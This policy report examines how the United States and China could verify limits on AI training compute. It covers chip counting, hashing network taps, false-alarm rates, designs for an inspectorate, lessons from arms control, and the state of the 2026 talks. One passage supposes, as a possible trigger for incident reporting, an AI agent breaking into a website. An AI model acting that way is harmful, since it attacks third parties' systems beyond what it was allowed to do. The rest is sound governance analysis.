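An inspector who knows only the number of chips and their top speed can still calculate the most operations a run of a given length could have performed. At a top speed of 10^15 operations per second each, 10,000 chips need 11.6 days to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations, so a shorter run can't have crossed it. Longer runs are harder to judge because the total depends on utilisation, the share of top speed the chips averaged. A 30-day run would stay below the threshold at 30 percent utilisation but exceed it at 50 percent.

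Baker, Kulp and colleagues observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that frontier developers were close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips could cross the lower threshold in about three days, so a yearly inspection would usually come too late.

A large site also has to account for its work very precisely. 100,000 chips running all year at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and a single run of 10^25 would be only 0.8 percent of that. An inspector who could explain 99 percent of the site's work therefore could not rule out an undeclared run of that size. With a threshold of 10^26, explaining a little over 92 percent would be enough. The higher threshold makes inspection much easier, but it leaves runs of between 10^25 and 10^26 operations unmonitored.

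Governments, not engineers, have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered the Americans three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and Washington asked for seven. The War on the Rocks article points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from seismologists.

### Counting the chips

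Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, divide the inspector's work into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as declared, that it followed the rules, that known chips did no large amount of undeclared work, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only half of hidden stocks, 50 percent is the better guide to how well the whole system works.

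Counting declared chips is the simplest part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds in its *Summary* of the paper that such inspections could begin almost immediately. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, so it has a reason to be optimistic about verification. But Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, also rates physical inspection as ready for use, though he warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. If the two governments disagree about a count, they can count again.

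Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under a million dollars to set up and run for several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways the United States could, within about a year, start checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They suggest that the same checks could help monitor international agreements. However, a timed reply is only as reliable as the secret key the chip uses to sign it, and MIRI warns that current chips can't protect their keys against a well-resourced attacker.

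Showing that no large stock is missing is much harder. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023, so inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to the data centre. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million of them for data centres in 2023. A stock of 10,000 would be about 0.25 percent of that year's shipments, yet it could reach the lower threshold in a month.

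Inspectors could use satellite images, heat measurements and electricity records to look for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips as the size of a hidden facility that outsiders could detect. But this figure comes from a single study, which doesn't establish the smallest detectable facility, and researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment. An inspector looking for missing chips would therefore have to combine gaps in shipping records, images and tips from informants, much as the IAEA does when it assesses a whole country. Two competent inspectors could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

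### Measuring how much work the chips did

Data centres already meter their electricity, and a large training run uses a lot of it for a long time. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough for rough detection, but it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for it.

Software does better when it also has data on network traffic and chip activity. In tests, such programs recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But if only 1 percent of all jobs were training, and a program correctly labelled 95 percent of both training and other jobs, only 16 percent of the jobs it labelled as training would actually be training. The tests used data from cooperative operators, and researchers have not systematically tested the programs on deceptive operators.

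A more exact method is to have each chip record its own work and sign the record, which is called attestation. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. The chip can also sign statements about the program it is running. In April 2026, however, Ansari judged this suitable for checking one chip at a time, not a training run across thousands. He cites an estimate that leading companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop secure meters, and that the meters would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough.

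The security problems may also be expensive to fix, because engineers can't repair most flaws in a chip's hardware after it leaves the factory. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the security features that it and AMD, another chipmaker, build into their products. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They see more promise in separate monitoring devices, which both sides could examine and add to existing chips.

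### Recording the work and repeating some of it

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya drafts a system of this kind for rival states that trust each other very little. Devices called network taps would copy the data passing through a data centre's cables and calculate a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work back from it to the data. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data.

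The inspecting state could later choose some of the hashes at random. The operator would have to put the matching data into a sealed test facility, which would check that the data still produced the same hashes. The facility could then repeat the computation to see if it gave the declared result. Both governments could compare the hashes themselves and would get the same answer.

Inspectors can keep the amount of checking manageable by choosing work to check at random. At the site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^25 operations would make up 0.8 percent of a year's work. If the operator had to make declarations covering every hour of chip time, inspectors who repeated 380 randomly chosen pieces of equal size would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one from that run. This assumes that a false declaration always fails the test, but Baker and colleagues list better tests for false records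 among the unsolved problems.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price. The traffic between chips inside the building is far heavier, and he expects that taps there would have to be introduced gradually. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a device for the outside cables that needs no processor trusted by both sides, and estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration model in a few months. The test facility may be a bigger obstacle. Both governments would have to believe that it gives honest results and leaks nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

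### Deciding what counts as training

Repeating a computation shows what the chips did, but someone still has to decide whether that work counts as a training run above the threshold. Developers often train a finished model further, and the agreement would have to say whether the extra computation adds to the original total. It would also have to say when work at two sites belongs to one run. The parties could settle many such questions in advance, but AI methods change quickly and new questions would come up.

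Baker and colleagues describe three ways to run the tests. Software with every step fixed beforehand gives both sides the same answer, but its designers have to foresee every case. Human auditors can investigate anything odd, but they see more of the host's secrets when they do. AI systems might be able to investigate too and then have their memory wiped, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

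Some rules would leave inspectors less to decide. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections, while its outside connections would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for taking part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would then have to check only the connections. Better methods of training across scattered sites could weaken this approach.

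Methods for checking training are also less mature than methods for checking the everyday use of finished models. In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant recommends starting with everyday use and auditing models after training until better methods are ready. Under the reference rule, the inspector would then learn about some runs only after they had finished.

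The inspector would also have to find out why checks failed. A mismatch might come from cheating, faulty equipment or a mistake in the test software. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one compliant piece of work in a million failed by accident, 3 million checks a day would produce about 1,100 false alarms a year. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but an inspectorate that got used to dismissing them might also dismiss a real violation.

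Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps that end in a finding of either error or malice, but he does not say what those steps should be. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could first ask for clarification, then investigate further, and in serious cases demand that a cluster be paused. At each step, somebody would have to judge whether the host's answer was good enough. Members of the commission in Korea disagreed over much the same question at Uiju.

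### People as a source of evidence

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. If automation reduced the team to 20 people, the chance would fall to 18 percent. The chances wouldn't be independent, because a government that frightened one employee would probably frighten the others. An inspector would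 also have to decide whether to believe the person who came forward.

### How ready the methods are

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises international dialogues on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cooperation between the two countries most likely to need these methods. Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. Judging by their names, the first category covers site visits and interviews, the second covers hashes and repeated computations, and the third covers taps, meters and secure chips. Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as discussion with governments and industry.

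Interest in proof extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that an AI system's developer shouldn't be the only one holding records of what the system did. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model or its data.

| Step | Main methods | Readiness in late 2026 | Can each side check the result for itself? |
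|---|---|---|---|
| Count declared chips | Site visits, cameras, timed replies | Visits are possible now, timed replies within a year or so | Yes, by counting again |
| Look for undeclared chips | Factory and shipping records, satellite images, informants | Partly usable, with unknown detection rates | No, the evidence needs weighing |
| Measure the amount of work | Power meters, counters in chips | Rough measurement now, secure counters years away | Yes for readings, but only partly for estimates based on them |
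| Confirm what the work was | Network taps, hashes, repeated samples | Designs and some components, no proven full system | Yes for a match, no for the cause of a mismatch |
| Decide whether it broke the rule | Fixed tests, auditors | Depends on the rule | Only where the parties fixed the definition and the test in advance |

The choice between a commission of delegates and a single administrator matters mostly for the checks marked "no" in the last column. A Chinese delegate, an American delegate and an international official should all get the same hash from the same data, but they may well disagree about whether a gap in the shipping records is evidence of a hidden stock.

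Even a hash is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the equipment. Cankaya's system needs constant monitoring of the building and cables, as well as random inspections of the devices. Neither side would rely on chips that the other had made. He adds that the host might insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. Technical checks therefore reduce the number of questions that need a trusted inspector, but people still have to guard the equipment.

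The methods that would rely least on an inspector's judgement are mostly the furthest from being ready to use. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty, such as secure meters in chips, were the least mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both findings can be true, because few governments had made such an effort by 2025. The field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss ways of producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

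### What else the inspector would learn

An inspector who checks chip counts, connections and network traffic learns much more than whether a training run crossed a threshold. The War on the Rocks article warns that the same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. It could also reveal how a leading laboratory organises its training, one of its most valuable secrets. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and here commercial and military work may share the same buildings and chips.

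Reports that seem harmless individually could together reveal sensitive information. A series of monthly totals might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and records of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, these reports could help a rival estimate when the laboratory's next model will be ready. The rival could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so the host has to consider what its data might reveal in the future as well as now.

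The article therefore proposes that any monitoring system should have "filterability". Both the technology and the institution would have to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country would have to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore secrets. Similarly, the engineering company Amodo recommends in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that the parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, while models, training data and customers' data stay hidden.

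The parties could limit the sealed test facility's output to a yes or a no, as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector. Each answer would contain at most one bit, so a thousand answers a day would add up to about 46 kilobytes a year, far too little to smuggle out a large AI model. A single yes can still reveal that a new training run has begun, but the host has to declare that anyway under the reference rule.

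Limiting the answers an inspector receives therefore protects a model better than it protects a schedule. It also makes a failed check harder to investigate, because finding the cause may require details the system was meant to hide. The War on the Rocks article treats it as conjecture that anyone could build a filter that would withstand a rival government.

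## Which arms-control findings carry over to training compute

Researchers have proposed several bodies to run a filter between a data centre and a rival government, and most of the proposals start from arms control. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement. It concludes that checking AI development would be about as hard as tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided governments prepared properly. They would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system that they could expand quickly. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, also covers chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, and draws lessons about balancing power between states and keeping up with rapid technical change.

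### The designs on offer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed design. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations but only 18 days to perform 10^22. Someone with a small unmonitored group of chips could therefore complete a run that needed approval, but not realistically a banned one.

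Under the draft agreement, a Coalition Technical Body would authorise training and keep a list of permitted methods. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its first members. With only two members, a majority requires both, so each government could block a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each government's own efforts to verify the other's compliance, including with satellites and signals intelligence. It combines an independent technical staff, the smallest possible commission of delegates, and two rivals monitoring each other. If a third member joined, two members could outvote the other, which could create the problem that Moscow complained of in Geneva.

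Inspectors under the draft would also have to meet a higher standard than arms-control inspectors usually have. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, and they note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching each serious attempt, and states made ten attempts, the chance of missing at least one would be 65 percent. A rule that only requires states to declare large runs could still work if inspectors occasionally missed a violation.

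Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It would run a worldwide monitoring network, like the test-ban organisation's, to gather power-grid data, chip export records, cloud-use patterns and information volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites after an anomaly or a state's request. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is close to the single-administrator model, but the proposal leaves open who would declare a violation.

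The United States and China could instead create a small technical secretariat and govern it jointly. The nearest precedent is ABACC, the agency that Brazil and Argentina share. Staff from both countries could follow an inspection plan agreed each year, so neither government would have to approve individual visits. Either could still block a change to the plan. Other countries would have to trust that the two governments weren't hiding something together. In South America, the IAEA helps to address this concern by drawing its own conclusions.

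In 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, which could inspect AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. Such an agency would have its own inspectors, and a board of states would judge their findings. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a lighter arrangement the same year, in which an international body would certify national regulators but not inspect AI companies itself. States could refuse to trade in certain goods with uncertified countries. This arrangement would keep foreign inspectors out of private laboratories, but it would work badly if a government were secretly helping its companies to cheat.

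The last design is mutual inspection, in which the United States and China would send officials to visit each other's data centres. Each government would judge the evidence for itself.

| Design | Who inspects | Who declares a violation | Can Washington or Beijing block that alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China coalition (Scher and colleagues) | Coalition inspectors, alongside each government's own intelligence | A council that starts with two states | Yes, while it has two members |
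| New inspectorate (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | International staff | Left open | No, if it copied the OPCW's voting rule |
| Joint technical secretariat | Staff from both countries | The two governments together | Yes |
| IAEA-style agency | International staff | A board of many states | No, though either could veto UN sanctions |
| US-China mutual inspection | Officials of the other country | Each government for itself | No, because there is no joint finding |

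Under all five designs, a government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

### What an AI agency could copy from the IAEA

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She rates each counterpart's technical, institutional and political feasibility and how soon it could be ready. She takes no side on whether to create an "IAEA for AI", an idea people often reject because chips are unlike uranium.

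Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works because the agency cross-checks what states declare against inspectors' findings and outside sources. She considers the agency's database of open sources the easiest tool to copy. Software searches for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts then correct the tags and discard mistakes, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An independent research group could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission.

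She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because AI companies already publish some information about their models. She gives a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre a low feasibility rating because it would require a central body with the power to demand it.

These ratings show that starting with the easy tools would limit what inspectors can learn. A database of news reports is easy to build because it needs no access, but for the same reason it can't show what is happening inside a closed data centre. It would mostly help inspectors decide where to look.

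Inspectors would also learn less from the hardware list than they do from its nuclear counterpart. Suppose a site starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 300. Inspectors should then find 11,700, and if they find 11,500, they know that 200 are missing. Chips are easier to count than uranium, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. But enriched uranium stays enriched, so inspectors can still measure it a year later. A chip used in a secret training run last month looks the same as one that wasn't, so inspectors would need records made at the time.

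### Blocking an adverse finding

The finding that unanimity blocks adverse reports carries over most directly. A government has as much to gain from suppressing a report about chips as one about fighter aircraft, and the two-member council in the coalition draft would let it do so. A jointly governed secretariat would have the same weakness if both governments had to approve its reports.

Technical checks reduce the damage somewhat. If both governments hold the same hashes and receive the result of each test, neither can stop the other from learning that a check has failed. A council could still fail to agree on whether the cause was cheating or faulty equipment, but each government would have evidence for its own decision, as under the INF Treaty.

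Countries such as India and France couldn't learn much about an American or Chinese data centre on their own, and a deadlocked council would tell them nothing. An agreement could therefore require the staff to send all members the result of each check, along with any dissenting technical opinion, before the council votes.

### Where to find the inspectors

UNSCOM borrowed experts from governments, which made Iraq suspicious. An AI inspectorate would find it even harder to do without borrowed staff, because AI companies pay far more than inspectorates do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million.

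A hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. That is roughly the OPCW's entire budget but only about 3 percent of the price of 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, so the money could be found. Persuading governments to pay an international official several times as much as a minister would be harder. They might prefer to borrow engineers whose employers would keep paying their salaries.

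Those employers would often be AI companies. An engineer on loan from an American AI company could take a Chinese competitor's methods back to that employer, or might want a job at the company under inspection. Hiring from uncommitted countries would help, but many people with the right experience work for American or Chinese firms. The Geneva negotiators failed to agree on ten posts at each seismic station for a similar reason.

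An inspectorate may not need many people who have trained leading AI models. Counting chips, checking seals and guarding network taps require hardware and security specialists, most of whom have never done so. The inspectorate could bring in outside experts for narrow questions, as UNMOVIC did with the Al Samoud 2 missile. The trade-off in secondment therefore applies most strongly to inspectors who have to judge what an unfamiliar program does. The inspectorate will need fewer of them if the rule only requires counting operations than if it bans particular research methods, as the coalition draft would.

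### Two rivals and everyone else

Mutual inspection is easy for two states but not for nearly two hundred. AI currently looks more like the bilateral case, since the United States and China lead its development and have the most reason to watch each other. Mutual inspection also wouldn't require either country to trust an international official.

Reciprocity would be uneven, though. Suppose the United States had 100 large data centres, China had 25, and each side could make 20 inspections a year. If inspectors chose sites at random, each Chinese site would have an 80 percent chance of a visit, compared with 20 percent for each American site. Quotas proportional to the number of sites would fix this, but the United States would then have to accept four times as many inspections as China. Inspectors would also have to visit chip factories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was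 trying to build its own range of chips, though it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories to know how many chips to expect.

The larger problem is computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips. Inspectors who could visit only the United States and China would miss a training run on rented chips in a third country. On 20 November President Donald Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Enforcing this would keep more of the chips in the United States, but it wouldn't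 affect those already abroad or owned by others.

Third countries matter more to some agreements than to others. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A ban on advanced training therefore needs nearly every capable country to take part. An agreement that only requires the two governments to declare their own large training runs could start with mutual inspection and a few host countries that agreed to admit inspectors.

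### Civilian chips in private hands

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons because it has both civilian and military uses. Sarin has no civilian use, they write, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast is weaker in practice because the OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants that handle dual-use chemicals. It would also matter less if the rule covered every training run above a compute threshold, because an inspector would need to measure the run but not decide what the model was for.

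Access is still a serious problem where military and commercial work share a site. An inspector checking a commercial training run might walk past computers doing intelligence work, so the host would have a legitimate reason to restrict the visit. The parties could require military work to move to separate buildings, but those buildings would then be the best place to hide an undeclared run. Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies especially strongly here because the technology is both widely used and hard to classify as military or civilian.

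Private ownership of inspected sites is less new to arms control. Soviet inspectors in Utah lived beside a plant owned by the company Hercules, and many of the chemical plants that the OPCW inspects are private. In the United States, an OPCW inspection of a private plant requires either the owner's consent or a warrant. AI companies have more to lose from a leak than most chemical firms, and large AI companies can move some of their work to another country. But a company that rents chips to many customers keeps billing records, which could help an inspector if the company had no part in the violation.

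### Sensors that depend on the host

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have an AI inspectorate rely mainly on continuous monitoring, partly because international inspectorates have used remote monitoring far more than parties inspecting each other have. The better reason is that a large cluster can finish a training run between visits.

A monitoring network for AI training would get less independent evidence than the test-ban organisation does. Shock waves from an underground explosion reach seismographs in other countries whether or not the host cooperates. Power-grid data and cloud records come from people whom the host government can order to falsify them. Inspectors could compare several sources, as the IAEA does, but a government that controls the grid, the data centre and the customs office could make their records match.

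The United States and China would therefore keep using their own satellites and intelligence, whatever body they created. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should protect these national technical means from interference, as bilateral treaties have done. That would help states with good intelligence check the inspectorate's work. Cyber operations would be hard to include in this protection because someone who breaks into a data centre's network, unlike a satellite photographing the building, could damage it or steal a model. The coalition draft nonetheless lists cyber capabilities among permitted national means, so its parties would have to define what counts as peaceful observation.

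### Triggers in place of accusations

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection at the OPCW. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that rights to request such inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. Protection can't be the whole explanation, because nobody has requested one against a state without a protector either. Accusers also risk embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

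The same reluctance could affect AI, particularly among smaller countries that buy chips from one power and sell goods to the other. Washington and Beijing are less reluctant. Bessent spoke publicly of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks on the same day that he praised the two governments' cooperation. But a government that freely makes public accusations may still hesitate to stake its reputation on what inspectors will find at a specific site.

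Automatic triggers would remove that burden, but they could require far more visits than anyone had planned for, as the Western criteria for tremors might have done in Geneva. Suppose a network for monitoring AI training checked 1,000 data centres once a day and raised a false alarm in 0.1 percent of compliant cases. This would lead to about 365 needless visits a year. An inspectorate with 100 inspectors, working in teams of five for two weeks at a time, could handle these because it could make 520 visits a year. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, there would be about 3,650 needless visits, seven times the inspectorate's capacity.

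Somebody would then have to raise the threshold for an alarm, and states would argue over who should do it. It might be simpler to give each side a quota of visits to sites of its choice, which it could pick using anomalies. The United States and Russia used almost all their inspections under New START because a routine visit did not imply an accusation. The finding about unused challenge rights therefore still applies to an AI agreement, but it supports routine inspections at least as strongly as automatic ones.

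### Rules that age within months

The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to get the Additional Protocol approved. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a six-year delay would span 3 to 12 cycles.

Better algorithms make this worse. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. If the trend continued for six years, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take 1.4 × 10^22. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' normal progress.

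To keep watching for the same capability, an inspectorate would need to lower its threshold every year. If it started by monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips, it would have to monitor clusters of about 370 after three years. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would then have to repeat about 10,000 randomly chosen pieces of work, instead of 380, to have the same chance of catching a run that crossed the threshold. But an agreement meant to give warning of the most advanced models might need a higher threshold, because leading developers keep using more chips. The parties would therefore have to agree on the threshold's purpose before agreeing on how to update it.

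If states didn't update an outdated rule, the staff would have the same choice as the IAEA's secretariat after Iraq. They could apply the rule faithfully, or reinterpret it and face complaints that they had exceeded their authority. The finding about drift therefore carries over strongly, at least as a warning. But the IAEA's changes were mostly ones that states had asked for, so they don't show that inspectorates routinely take power when rules become outdated.

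States can reduce drift by deciding in advance who may change which rules. Scher and colleagues would let the Coalition Technical Body elaborate the list of dangerous AI activities and decide which training methods are allowed, so updating these would not count as drift. But the staff would have great power over a valuable industry, and if reversing a decision required the council to act, either government on the council would need the other's agreement. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments have to agree on a change, but that works only while the two governments get on well enough to agree. It might be safer for the staff's changes to lapse after a year unless the council renewed them, though either government could then use the deadline to bargain over something else.

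| Finding from arms control | Main reason it should carry over | Main reason it might not | Strength of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity blocks adverse findings | Governments still want to protect themselves | Both sides may hold the same technical results | Strong |
| Secondment buys expertise and creates suspicion | AI engineers are scarce and very well paid | Many checks don't need them | Strong for judging programs, weaker for counting |
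| Two rivals can inspect each other, many states can't | The United States and China lead AI development | Companies can rent chips in other countries | Moderate |
| Standing inspectorates invest in remote monitoring | Large runs can finish between visits | Much of the data comes from the host | Moderate |
| States leave challenge rights unused | A failed accusation is embarrassing | The two rivals accuse each other readily | Moderate |
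| Inspectorates drift when rules lag behind practice | AI changes much faster than nuclear technology | States can delegate updates openly | Strong as a warning, though the evidence of drift is thin |

### Joint tests by national institutes

The closest existing equivalent to joint inspection of AI is joint testing by national AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the capabilities and risks of advanced models. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a publicly released Meta model, in a pilot exercise. The American and British institutes also tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI late that year. They mostly ran separate, complementary tests, which let them test for more things but gave them few results to compare.

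A second exercise, which Singapore's institute led in 2025, came closer to checking agreement. Institutes from several countries gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to see whether the models would give harmful answers. Both people and an AI system graded the answers. The models' safeguards varied between languages, as did the AI grader's reliability compared with the human reviewers. The institutes concluded that they needed better translations and clearer instructions for human graders. In a third exercise, on AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, they focused more on testing methods than on scores.

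The institutes therefore agreed only in part, even though they were friendly, had the same models and had no reason to mislead each other. Chance makes some differences unavoidable. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of prompts and two institutes each try 100, one could easily record 6 failures and the other 14. An agreement that restricted models according to test scores would need common prompts, settings and graders, and a margin for such variation. Counting training operations would leave less room for honest disagreement, but governments would learn less about what a model can do.

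The three exercises show that officials from different countries can agree on a test and learn why their results differ. They provide much less evidence about inspection between rivals, because China took part in none of them, the institutes tested models that companies had already supplied or published, and nobody had to look for a hidden model.

### Where the US-China talks stand in December 2026

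The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their published statements match closely, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and the passages on AI contain nothing about inspection.

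An incident channel is only as useful as the information each government chooses to send. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and probably assign technical staff. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into a website in either country might be one trigger. The technical staff could be the start of a joint secretariat, but under the present agreement they would have no right to check anything in the other country.

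Bessent gave a fuller account of American aims on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, and on 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported that nobody explained what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

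Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Monitoring it could be harder than monitoring training compute, because an inspector would have to learn whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation before approving it, and the evidence would be inside military command systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower statement about human control of nuclear weapons, also without any provision for checking compliance.

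As of December 2026, no published AI agreement between the United States and China provides for inspection. The political conditions for one are mixed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes friendly meetings alongside new American limits on chips. Analysts expected China to respond in kind if more limits followed. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support, but he still saw some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

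Even Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, would begin with confidence-building and transparency and add stricter measures in stages. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be an early stage. Companies in both countries publish models that anyone can download, so American and Chinese officials could run the same tests on the same model without entering each other's data centres. They would learn how often their results differ when neither side is hiding anything. They would need to know this before treating a difference as evidence of cheating.
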